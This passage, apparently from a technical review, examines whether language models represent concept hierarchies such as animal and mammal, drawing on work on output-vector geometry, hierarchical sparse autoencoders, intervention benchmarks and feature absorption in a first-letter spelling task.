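2. For the same reason it must have one common dot product with all non-animal words. Shifting every output-word vector by the same amount changes no probability, so one can choose the shift that makes this common value zero.
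3. One can now set the vector's length so that its dot product with each animal word equals its own squared length. Doing the same for "mammal" gives a second vector. The mammal vector minus the animal vector separates mammals from other animals, and that choice is also below "animal".
4. Adding the animal vector must not change that choice either. Under the causal inner product, the direction that changes a choice is the direction that separates its words, so the animal vector can have no component along the difference.

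In symbols, with ℓ for a concept's vector,

$$\ell_{parent} \cdot (\ell_{child} - \ell_{parent}) = 0$$

The child residual is then the child's vector minus the parent's. By similar reasoning, the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors of any two of its children.

For illustration, suppose the animal vector has squared length 1 and the mammal vector has squared length 2. Adding each vector to a context vector changes the logits by these amounts:

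| Vector added | Mammal words | Other animal words | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mammal | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal minus animal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The requirement stops edits to the parent from affecting the children, but edits to a child can still affect the parent. Adding the difference makes mammal words more probable and words for other animals less probable, so the total probability of animal words can rise or fall, depending on which animals the context already favoured.

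The theorem also applies only to concept vectors that meet the requirement exactly, and the right angle expresses that requirement geometrically. Experiments must determine whether a real model has such vectors, and Park and colleagues expect training to produce them only approximately.

### Measurements on WordNet concepts

WordNet is a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each entry, Park and colleagues collected the words that belong to it or to anything below it, and kept entries with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words have a high average and a small spread.

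They first tested whether the vectors generalize to unseen words. They estimated each vector from 70 percent of a concept's words and projected the rest onto it, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for the concept's words and 0 for others. For most noun concepts in Gemma, the projections were near 1 for held-out words and near 0 for random words. When they shuffled the output-word vectors among the words, the projections of held-out words fell to about 0, so the result depends on which words have which vectors.

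The test of the theorem itself is the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. The researchers compared this with several baselines:

| Output-word vectors | Parent | Words used for the estimates | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True parent | Full lists | Near 0 |
| Original | Random concept | Full lists | Far below 0 |
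| Shuffled | True parent | Full lists | Near 0 |
| Original | True parent | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | True parent | Separate 70% samples | Around −0.2 |

Results for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3, were similar. The right angle disappeared when Park and colleagues centred Gemma's output-word vectors without whitening them. This limits what the theorem implies for sparse autoencoders, whose decoder directions are usually compared in the raw activation space. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of inner layers open.

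They also report a test under the heading "Intervention". They added the vector for a choice between two parent concepts to the context vector, and gave the mean change in the logit difference between pairs of words, with its standard deviation:

| Vector added | Change for the parent's word pairs | Child choice | Change for the child's word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
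| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the choices between child concepts hardly change, as required, but the choices for individual pairs do. For a mammal and a reptile one standard deviation from the mean, the logit difference changes by about 1.2, which multiplies or divides their odds by more than three.

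This test did not involve running the model. Adding a vector changes the logit difference by the dot product of that vector with the difference between two output-word vectors. The researchers note that this change is the same for every context, so the whole table can be computed from the output-word vectors alone. The vectors in the table also came from the full word lists, so the same words were used for estimation and testing. The projections and cosines come from the output-word vectors too, and none of the paper's evidence comes from editing an activation and running further layers.

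### The same right angles for nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the right angles would appear for almost any concepts. They first posted the analysis on a forum in December 2024, in response to the workshop version of the geometry paper, and later presented it at ICLR, which published that paper's full version. They ran the original code on new word lists, including five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated words each. One category contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots looked much the same as those for the animal categories. Plots for the animal categories also looked much the same when the output-word vectors were random instead of trained.

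Golechha and colleagues blame the whitening step. If the space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all the output token vectors exactly perpendicular, and the theorem would hold for any invented hierarchy. Their example has six tokens, *a* to *f*, of which *a*, *b* and *c* are called "bleggs" and each get their own subtype. Taking averages as concept vectors, the blegg vector is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, and the vector for the subtype containing only *a* is *a*. The difference is (2*a* − *b* − *c*)/3, and its dot product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9, which is zero. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. But random directions in that many dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02, and Golechha and colleagues expect the theorem to hold approximately by default.

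High dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the child-minus-parent vector contains the parent's vector. If parent and child were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine in the test would be −0.71, and the random-parent baseline is indeed far below 0. The cosine returns to zero because the parent's list includes the child's words. A reader made this point in a comment on the forum post, and Park and colleagues derive it in an appendix. For perpendicular word vectors of equal length, the child's average has the same dot product with the parent's average as the parent's average has with itself, so the cosine is zero.

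The argument extends to words whose vectors aren't perpendicular. Suppose a parent's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and its children divide those words into equal groups. The differences between the children and the parent then add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. If the children are also about equally close to the parent, each of those dot products must be near zero. This condition may hold for mammals, birds and fish, and it also holds for random groups of words. The appendix treats linear discriminant analysis as similar enough to averaging for this purpose, though the two aren't quite the same.

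The critics are therefore right about the full-list result, and the shuffled baseline in the geometry paper agrees with them. The separate 70 percent samples are a better test. They break the inclusion, because only about 70 percent of the child's sampled words also appear in the parent's sample. For perpendicular word vectors, averages then give a cosine of

$$-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{\rho - 0.4}}$$

where ρ is the size of the parent's list divided by the size of the child's. This is −0.24 when the parent's list is twice as long and −0.19 when it is three times as long, which fits the measured value of around −0.2 for shuffled vectors. The original vectors stayed near 0 because real animal words have enough in common that any large sample of them gives nearly the same "animal" vector. Golechha and colleagues report no version of their nonsense experiment with separate samples, and the shuffled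 baseline suggests that it would fail there.

The vectors of sibling concepts are also evidence against the broadest version of the objection. "Mammal" and "bird" have few words in common, so inclusion can't make their vectors similar. Park and colleagues found that siblings' vectors were similar in the original model and nearly perpendicular after shuffling. This supports the idea of a shared "animal" component, which we wouldn't expect in the vectors of nonsense categories.

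Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy lie around zero on the "sadness" axis, whereas they expected negative values. This measurement is consistent with the theorem, because the theory assigns zero to every word outside a concept. This part of their objection is therefore about what a concept vector should do. Making joyful words less likely than neutral ones would require a different kind of vector, one for the choice between joy and sadness.

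The four original researchers don't appear to have published a direct reply. Their slides for the ICLR talk (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) include the shuffled comparison for sibling concepts but not the objection. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), three of them and a new co-author raise a different problem with the earlier work, which is that keeping some logit differences constant doesn't keep probabilities constant. This time they steered real context vectors, from Gemma-3-4B. In one example the text ended "to build and", and they added a vector that should turn plain verbs into third-person ones, such as "maintain" into "maintains". At intermediate strengths, much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to".

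*The Information Geometry of Softmax* proposes a remedy, dual steering, which chooses each small step so that the average output-word vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities, moves along the concept's direction. Dual steering preserved the probabilities of unrelated words better than plain addition. But the experiments steer choices such as English or French and present or past tense, so they don't compare a parent concept with its children. They also edit only the final context vector, and the paper leaves intermediate layers to future work.

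### The same pattern from word co-occurrence

If the shared "animal" component is real, it might still have a cause that has nothing to do with how the model computes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that it comes from which words appear near each other in text. For each pair of words they compare the probability *P*<sub>ij</sub> of appearing close together with the value expected by chance:

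$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

*M* is 1 for two words that appear together three times as often as chance would predict, and 0 for two unrelated words. On English Wikipedia, the average *M* falls with the number of steps between the words in WordNet, roughly as 1.967*e*<sup>−1.235*d*</sup> at distance *d*. By this formula, *M* is about 0.57 for a parent and child, which are one step apart, and about 0.17 for two siblings, which are two steps apart.

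In simple word embeddings such as word2vec, the dot products between word vectors approximate *M*. Nava and Wyart proved that if *M* depends only on distance in a regular tree, and falls as that distance grows, the main directions of variation follow the tree from coarse to fine. The first direction varies only with depth. A later one separates plants from animals, and those after it separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in embeddings built from the Wikipedia counts and in Gemma-2B's output-word vectors. In both, the match to the tree was well above baselines with shuffled labels.

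They then repeated the parent-child test on Gemma and on synthetic word vectors computed from the fitted formula, using the same estimator and separate 70 percent samples. In both cases the cosines were concentrated near zero, while random parents gave values well away from zero. The synthetic vectors don't come from a language model and have no later layers, so a near-zero cosine alone isn't evidence that anything reads the parent separately.

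The synthetic test is somewhat weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its word vectors are computed from WordNet distances and two numbers fitted to Wikipedia, so WordNet's tree is built into them. The embeddings built from actual counts show the coarse-to-fine order, but Nava and Wyart don't report the parent-child cosine for them. The synthetic results also varied more than Gemma's, and the directions weren't exactly perpendicular even without noise. Still, the averaging argument needs symmetrical siblings, and a formula that depends only on distance provides them.

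Tracing the geometry to word statistics also doesn't settle whether the model uses it. Training could give animal words a common component because they occur in similar contexts, and the network could then rely on that component. Nava and Wyart show that one can't infer a mechanism for handling hierarchies from the geometry alone.

### What the geometry predicts about interventions

As a hypothesis about a model's last step, the account makes fairly specific predictions. Adding the parent's vector should raise the logits of all the parent's words by about the same amount and leave the odds between its children unchanged. Adding the child residual should raise the child's logit relative to its siblings'. It may also change the parent's total probability, so such a change at the output isn't evidence against the hierarchy. In H, by contrast, a separate unit measures "animal" directly, and adding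 *r*<sub>dog</sub> doesn't change it. The two accounts differ because a language model's last step has no such unit, so the parent can be measured only through its words.

The last step uses the "animal" component in the sense that the logit of every animal word depends on it. This is nearly automatic, because logits are linear in the context vector. If all animal words share a component, adding it to the context vector must raise all their logits. A detector like the one in F, which responds only when "animal" and "dog" are both present, needs a threshold, so it can't occur in this step. Earlier parts of the network have many thresholds, and a layer there could be unaffected by the shared component, respond to it alone, or respond to it only in combination with a child.

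H and F have the same perpendicular directions, so those directions can't show which of these happens. Dictionaries designed after this geometry can't settle the question either if their only support is that their latents have the angles the geometry predicts. The evidence for the geometry is also weaker in the layers where most sparse autoencoders operate. Nava and Wyart found that the coarse-to-fine order was above chance in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, but much weaker than in the output-word vectors.

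## Hierarchical dictionaries on activation measures and intervention benchmarks

Researchers have built a hierarchy into the training of several dictionaries and report that the resulting hierarchies are good. Most of their evidence comes from latent activations and decoder directions. Some comes from editing the network's activations, but none of those experiments compares the effects of editing a parent latent with those of editing its own children.

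### How each dictionary ties a child to its parent

Matryoshka dictionaries link parent latents to child latents only indirectly, through a loss that sums the reconstruction errors of nested prefixes of the dictionary. If an "animal" latent were inactive on text about dogs because a later "dog" latent covered it, prefixes that include "animal" but not "dog" would reconstruct that text badly. This keeps the general latent active on dogs, but researchers still have to infer afterwards which latents are parents of which.

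*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tests the idea on an artificial tree of features in 20 dimensions. The standard dictionary's parent latents did not activate when their children were active, while the nested dictionary recovered directions close to the true ones. The same thing happened in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had both specific latents and a general latent without such gaps. According to the paper, the gap obscures the fact that the model treats Lily as a female name. However, this comparison involved no edits, so it shows only that the information is present in the activation.

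The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues gives each top-level latent a small autoencoder of its own. This autoencoder runs only if its parent is among the 32 most active top-level latents, and it adds one child's contribution to the parent's:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} \big( z_j\, d_j + \text{child}_j(x) \big)$$

Here *z*<sub>j</sub> is the parent's activation. A further loss term, weighted 0.1, trains the parents to reconstruct *x* without their children, so that they do more than switch children on.

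Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. It reconstructed them better than a standard dictionary and showed less absorption. Its latents also depended less on language. When the researchers translated English passages into French and compared the eight most active latents on the last token, the two sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard dictionary.

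They did run the language model on edited activations, but they replaced the whole activation with its reconstruction. The closest they came to testing a parent was a remark that adding one top-level latent, for magazines and news sites, to the residual stream strongly promotes words such as "Forbes", "Bloomberg" and "CNN". They give no such result for its children, so the effects of parent and child can't be compared.

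The H-SAE's design comes from the geometry of output-word vectors. Muchane and colleagues found that the latents for those vectors had coherent meaning only after whitening. For the layer 20 experiments, they describe scaling the activations to length 1 but don't mention whitening. The geometry is therefore weak support for the hierarchy that the H-SAE found in that layer.

The similarly named HSAE of Luo and colleagues consists of four dictionaries, ranging in size from 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and each dictionary reconstructs *x* independently. Every 5,000 steps, training assigns each latent in a larger dictionary the most similar latent in the next smaller one as its parent, but leaves the 20 percent with the weakest matches without a parent. One loss term penalises the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's contributions. Training also randomly replaces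 some parents' contributions with those sums.

"Child" therefore means different things in the two designs. An H-SAE adds the child's contribution to the parent's, as *r*<sub>dog</sub> is added to *v*, whereas an HSAE's children contribute a more detailed substitute for the parent's contribution. Removing an HSAE child therefore also removes much of what its parent represents, even without absorption.

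On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, HSAE parents were active on 77 percent of their children's activations, compared with 66 percent for links added after training the dictionaries separately. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the figures were 35 and 31 percent, so even with the HSAE, the typical parent was inactive on most of its child's activations.

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues uses the gate that switches off the children of inactive parents, and adds a nested loss that trains each level, together with all the levels above it, to reconstruct *x*. During training, the algorithm also moves children that never activate to parents with larger accumulated losses.

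### A "time" parent with a political child

Cao and colleagues trained their dictionaries on layer 5 of GPT-2 small and found that perfect activation coverage can link unrelated latents. One of their parent latents was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". The coverage rule gave it three children. Two were active on particular kinds of time expression, but the third was active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat".

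The third link arose because the "time" latent was slightly active on the party names, and the coverage ratio counts any activation above zero. A higher cutoff would remove this link, but it wouldn't fix the links to another latent, which was active on about 20 percent of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Most of the interpretable, less frequent latents were active only where this one was, so the coverage rule made it their parent.

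Cao and colleagues therefore added a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the tokens on which the child latent is active. The probe's weights form a direction *d*\*<sub>c</sub>, which they treat as the true direction of the child's concept. The score is the smaller of two similarities:

$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d^*_c \cdot d_c,\; d^*_c \cdot d_p\big)$$

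The score is high only if both decoder directions point partly along the child's concept. The "time" latent had low similarity with the probe for party names, so that link fails the condition.

The reconstruction condition isn't sufficient alone either. For the "Monday" latent, the "time" parent ranked third in similarity with the probe, and a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranked second. Coverage helps exclude the prefix latent, so Cao and colleagues require both conditions.

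However, neither condition involves an intervention. The probe's direction comes from stored activations, and the other two directions come from the dictionary. Networks H and F have identical activations, so they get identical scores. For example, the linear probe that separates dog text from cat text and other text by the widest margin has a cosine of 0.82 with *r*<sub>dog</sub> and 0.41 with *v*. With an ideal dictionary, the score is 0.41 in both networks, although only H reads "animal" separately.

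The Tree SAE produced many more pairs that met both conditions than the Matryoshka and standard dictionaries did. But the gate guarantees coverage, and Cao and colleagues offer a proof that the nested loss favours a high reconstruction score, so success on these measures mainly shows that training achieved what its designers intended. Cao and colleagues ran the language model only with the whole reconstruction in place of the activation, as Muchane and colleagues had done.

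### Parents that are more specific than their children

Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of dictionary on image models and found that an H-SAE can have consistent co-activation even when its hierarchy has very little meaning. To measure how specific a latent is, they averaged the similarity between the embeddings of images that activated it, weighting stronger activations more heavily. A latent for tennis rackets should score higher than one for sport, because images of rackets resemble each other more. A parent-child pair passes if the child scores higher than the parent.

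About half of random pairs would pass, but almost none of the H-SAE's parent-child pairs did, so by this measure its parents were almost always more specific than their children. Grandien and colleagues also looked at examples and report that the children either were more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. The architecture makes a child's activation depend on its parent's but doesn't make the child represent a narrower concept.

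This shows that the gate alone isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the examples from text, such as the "marriage" latent with children for divorce and engagement. The H-SAE in the image study had only 361 parents, compared with 8,000 or 16,000 in those examples, and its data were very different.

The Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues, which nests dictionary sizes, scored around chance on abstractness. Another Matryoshka version, which nests the number of active latents, produced the only graphs with substantial depth in the main comparison, and its children were active with their parents more often. Even the standard dictionary, with links drawn afterwards, scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. Its main weakness was inconsistent activation.

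Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent latent remains active but weakens as the child grows stronger. Partial absorption would produce this pattern. If the parent's encoder direction is *v* − δ*r*<sub>dog</sub>, a text with "animal" at strength *s*<sub>a</sub> and "dog" at strength *s*<sub>d</sub> gives the parent latent an activation of *s*<sub>a</sub> − δ*s*<sub>d</sub>. For a given strength of "animal", zeroing the parent latent would then remove the least "animal" from the texts where "dog" is strongest. Coverage would still be perfect as long as the activation stayed above zero.

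The learned links also depend on the image model. One "pool" latent had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this grouping to CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, because the word "pool" connects all three. They suggest that hierarchies could make steering more consistent, but they did not test steering.

### Three benchmarks that edit the activation

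Three common benchmark scores involve interventions. All are part of *SAEBench*, a collection of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned a misleading shortcut. In one version, the experimenter trains it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The probe learns to rely partly on gender. The experimenter then ablates the latents most relevant to gender and tests the probe on a balanced set of biographies:

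$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{fair} - A_{biased}}$$

*A*<sub>biased</sub> is the probe's accuracy before the ablation, *A*<sub>ablated</sub> is its accuracy afterwards, and *A*<sub>fair</sub> is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If these were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95, the score would be 0.33, meaning the ablation recovered a third of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

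Targeted probe perturbation uses several classes, such as professions, with one probe for each. The experimenter ablates the latents most relevant to class *i* and records the fall in the accuracy of every probe *j*, written Δ<sub>ij</sub>:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{mean}_{i}\, \Delta_{ii} - \text{mean}_{i \ne j}\, \Delta_{ij}$$

A high score means that ablating the "nurse" latents damages the "nurse" probe and leaves the "professor" probe mostly intact.

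Both tests feed the edited activation directly to a probe at the layer where the dictionary operates, and the language model's later layers never process it. Both scores must therefore be the same for H and F, because the dictionary and the probes depend only on activations that the two networks share. These tests measure control over a probe, which is weaker than control over the model's output.

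RAVEL, which Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, does run the later layers. It uses entities with several attributes, such as cities with a country, a continent and a language. To change the country of Paris, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo and copies the values of selected latents into a run about Paris. The model should then answer Japan when asked for the country of Paris, but its answers about other attributes, such as the language, should stay the same. The cause score measures whether the country changes, the isolation score measures whether the other attributes stay the same, and RAVEL averages the two.

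### Less absorption without better interventions

Luo and colleagues compared each of the HSAE's four dictionaries with a separately trained flat dictionary of the same size. At 16,384 latents, the results were as follows, with higher scores better on every measure:

| Measure | HSAE | Flat dictionary | Edit | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from absorption | 0.922 | 0.844 | None | Nowhere |
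| Sparse probing | 0.873 | 0.855 | None | Nowhere |
| Correlation removal | 0.324 | 0.338 | Ablate 20 latents | A probe at the same layer |
| RAVEL | 0.654 | 0.661 | Copy latents from another run | The model's answer |

The first row is one minus the average share absorbed, so the HSAE halved absorption, from 0.156 to 0.078. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents identify a concept, also improved slightly. Both scores that involve an intervention were slightly lower.

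The HSAE's two losses, by 0.014 and 0.007, are too small to count against it, and the results don't include a spread across training runs. On correlation removal, the HSAE was ahead in the smallest dictionaries, by 0.272 to 0.245, and behind at the other three sizes. On RAVEL, it was behind at three sizes and tied at one. Luo and colleagues call the overall performance comparable, which seems fair. But the large improvement in absorption didn't produce any clear improvement on the intervention benchmarks.

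Part of the reason may be that correlation removal ablates 20 latents together. Suppose a general "female" latent does not activate on some names because more specific latents have absorbed them. The experimenter can ablate many of those specific latents along with the general one and still remove most of the gender information. Absorption would matter much more in a test that ablates only the general latent.

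*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that nested dictionaries outperformed standard ones on Gemma-2-2B in targeted concept erasure, a family of tests that includes correlation removal and probe perturbation. The nested dictionaries also had less absorption, but they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. As dictionaries grew, the nested design often performed as well or better, while other designs got worse. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the flat dictionaries' correlation removal score rose at every step from 2,048 to 16,384 latents. The two findings are compatible, since the nested dictionaries had 65,536 latents and any deterioration may begin above 16,384.

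Both the HSAE and the Matryoshka dictionaries reduced absorption, but only the Matryoshka dictionaries were reported to improve erasure. The experiments differed in dictionary size and in the flat dictionaries used for comparison, so they can't show which design is better for interventions. They suggest, however, that a low absorption score doesn't guarantee a high intervention score.

Neither result tests a hierarchy. Luo and colleagues evaluated each level as an independent dictionary, without using the links between levels. Reassigning every child in the HSAE to a random parent after training would leave the scores of all four dictionaries unchanged. A good score may show that training with a hierarchy produces useful latents, but not that the links are correct.

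The concepts in the tests aren't suitable for this purpose either, because gender and profession aren't parent and child. Professions are closer to siblings, so probe perturbation measures how well an ablation separates one sibling from another. The metric can therefore penalise a useful parent latent. If the classes were dogs, cats and cars, an "animal" latent might be among the most relevant to dogs. Ablating it would also lower the accuracy of the "cat" probe, and the score would count that as an unwanted side effect.

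### Country and continent in RAVEL

RAVEL includes something close to a parent and child. A city's country usually determines its continent, though some countries, such as France with its overseas departments, have cities on more than one. Apart from such exceptions, "in France" implies "in Europe", so "in Europe" is a parent of "in France" under the implication-based definition. But RAVEL treats country and continent as separate attributes, so an ideal edit changing Paris's country to Japan would make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

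That combination is informative because no real city has it. Let the activation for Paris be *v*<sub>Europe</sub> + *r*<sub>France</sub>, and suppose that three networks compute the answers differently. Network H reads continent and country separately. Network F has a detector for each country that needs both parts, and it gets the continent from those detectors. Network C, for "country first", reads only the country part and then looks up the continent.

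| Activation after the edit | H: country, continent | F: country, continent | C: country, continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>Europe</sub> + *r*<sub>France</sub> (no edit) | France, Europe | France, Europe | France, Europe |
| *v*<sub>Europe</sub> + *r*<sub>Germany</sub> | Germany, Europe | Germany, Europe | Germany, Europe |
| *v*<sub>Europe</sub> + *r*<sub>Japan</sub> | Japan, Europe | None, none | Japan, Asia |
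| *v*<sub>Asia</sub> + *r*<sub>France</sub> | France, Asia | None, none | France, Europe |
| *v*<sub>Asia</sub> + *r*<sub>Japan</sub> | Japan, Asia | Japan, Asia | Japan, Asia |

Replacing France with Germany can't distinguish the three networks, for the same reason that replacing "dog" with "cat" couldn't, but replacing France with Japan while keeping the Europe part distinguishes all of them.

RAVEL gives a perfect score only to H. In C, changing the country also changes the continent, which RAVEL counts as a failure of isolation even though the inference from Japan to Asia is correct. A network may well use the hierarchy this way, deriving the general property from the specific one. A low isolation score for country and continent could therefore mean either that the dictionary failed to separate two features or that the network correctly derived one from the other.

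The choice of latents makes the result even harder to interpret. In *SAEBench*, a training procedure selects the latents for each attribute to score well on cause and isolation. For F, it could select both the continent and the country latents, which would give a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0 on the continent question. The average would be 0.5, the same as for C. H would also get 0.5 if the dictionary's "Japan" latent had absorbed "Asia", since copying that latent would change both answers. All three explanations can therefore give the same score, which RAVEL then averages with the results for attributes that have no such relation.

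The overall scores of 0.654 and 0.661 can't distinguish these cases. A separate score for continent answers after country edits, using only pairs of cities on different continents, would help. Even then, the result could be evidence about the links in the dictionary's hierarchy only if the selected latents were a parent and child in it.

### Swapping a parent for its child in the running model

The random replacement in HSAE training suggests a more direct test. Luo and colleagues want a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's contributions to be interchangeable, so they replace one with the other in about 5 percent of cases. (Their formula, taken literally, gives 95 percent, but they call 5 percent the perturbation rate.) During training, they check only whether the result still reconstructs *x*. One could make the same replacement while the language model runs and measure the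 effect on its output.

The direction of the swap matters. Suppose an HSAE parent has two children, whose contributions are *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub> and *v* + *r*<sub>cat</sub>. If dogs and cats are equally common, the parent's best single direction is the average of the two, *v* + ½*r*<sub>dog</sub> + ½*r*<sub>cat</sub>. On dog text, replacing this parent with its active child in the smaller dictionary's reconstruction gives the ordinary activation, *v* + *r*<sub>dog</sub>, so we learn nothing from this swap.

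Replacing the child's contribution with the parent's gives an activation for an animal of no particular kind. H still outputs 1 for "animal", and it outputs 0.5 each for "dog" and "cat". In F, neither detector passes its threshold, so all three outputs are zero. A partial swap is enough to distinguish H from F. Moving the activation a tenth of the way from the child's contribution to the parent's leaves "animal" at 1 in H but lowers it to 0.9 in F.

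In a language model, words true of all animals, such as "breathes", should keep their probability, while "barks" should lose some. The experimenter would also need to swap in the contribution of an unrelated parent, scaled to change the activation by the same amount. If the probability of "breathes" fell just as much with the true parent as with the unrelated one, the test would give no evidence that the later layers use the link.

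If the swap did not change the output, the result would be hard to interpret. HSAE training pushes the parent's contribution and the sum of its children's contributions to be similar, and if they were identical, the swap would have no effect in any network. The experimenter should therefore divide the change in output by the size of the change in the activation. Flat dictionaries linked after training would be a useful comparison, because their training does not make parents and children interchangeable.

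Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the swaps during training had a modest effect. They predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and measured the average mismatch with its actual activity. The mismatch was 36.1 for links between separate dictionaries and 21.3 for the full HSAE. Removing the loss term that matches parents to children raised it to 29.7, while removing only the random swaps raised it by 0.9. These figures measure which latents are active, so they don't predict how a swap would change the model's answers.

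## Ablating parent and child latents in language models

Ablating a single parent or child latent can, at least in principle, show what it contributes, which benchmark scores can't do because they combine the effects of many latents. The best-studied case is a spelling task.

### The ablation procedure

To ablate latent *i* at one layer and one token, an experimenter takes six steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the activation *x*.
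2. Encode *x* into latent activations, and decode these into the reconstruction *x̂*.
3. Store the error, ε = *x* − *x̂*.
4. Replace the latent's activation with a constant *c*, usually zero or the latent's mean over some set of texts.
5. Decode again, add ε, and run the remaining layers on the result.
6. Compare the output with that of the unedited run, usually through a difference between logits.

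Together, steps 2 to 5 change the activation to

$$x' = x - (f_i(x) - c)\, d_i$$

If the experimenter leaves out ε, the right comparison is a run on the full reconstruction, not the original model.

Zero is a natural replacement value for a latent that is inactive on most text. But a latent that is nearly always active rarely takes that value, so later layers may respond to the unusual activation instead of the missing information. Replacing the activation with its mean avoids this problem, but the mean depends on which texts are averaged. If every prompt is about a dog or a cat and the "animal" latent has activation 1 on all of them, its mean over those prompts is also 1, and setting it to its mean changes nothing. To ablate a parent latent this way, the experimenter needs to average over texts that include some where the parent is inactive.

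The output measure also has to match the level of the hierarchy. The logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat" suits the child latent "dog", because both words share the parent "animal". For the parent, one could compare the average logit of many animal words with that of many other words. The logit difference between "dog" and "table" is less useful, since ablating either latent could reduce it.

### The first letter of "short"

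Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that stated the first letters of a few words and ended with an incomplete line for a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They edited the activation at the token "dog" and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. In this task, "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" is one of its children.

They trained a linear probe for each letter to find out which activations contained it, then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. These latents identified first letters less well than the probes in every dictionary. The latents missed many words in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and responded to words that start with other letters in dictionaries with many.

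One dictionary for layer 3 had a good "starts with S" latent, number 6510, but it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as latent 6510's usual activation, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to what latent 6510 usually adds.

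Ablating latent 1085 lowered the score for S by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Because the score is a logit difference, a fall of 6 divides the odds by about 400. The latent for a single word therefore carried the letter, as it would under complete absorption. However, zeroing a fully absorbed child removes the parent's output in both H and F, so this result can't distinguish them.

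In a more informative follow-up experiment, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, and they conclude that the S component was responsible for the first result. They don't specify whether the comparison run still contained that component. If it did, as the retained error term suggests, the second ablation removed only the child residual and the model could still name the letter, which fits H but not F.

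So for this one word, the evidence favours a network that reads "starts with S" separately, but it is incomplete. Other latents or the error term may have kept enough information about "short" to hide an effect, and the experiment measured only the letter. A complete test would also remove the S component and check an output that depends on the word's meaning, such as the logit of "tall" when a prompt asks for the opposite of "short".

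In another experiment, the researchers zeroed the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for a random new letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this shifted the model's answer substantially toward the new letter. No ordinary text combines the word "short" with the feature "starts with D", so a network that computed the letter only from the word's identity shouldn't respond this way. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain the unchanged answers, but the paper doesn't report whether those words were the absorbed ones.

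### How often children absorb the letter

Chanin and colleagues then automated the search. For each letter, they identified one or more main latents. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They collected the words that the probe classified correctly even though all the main latents were inactive. For these words, they used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each latent. This method approximates many separate ablations by adding up gradients between two activations.

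A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

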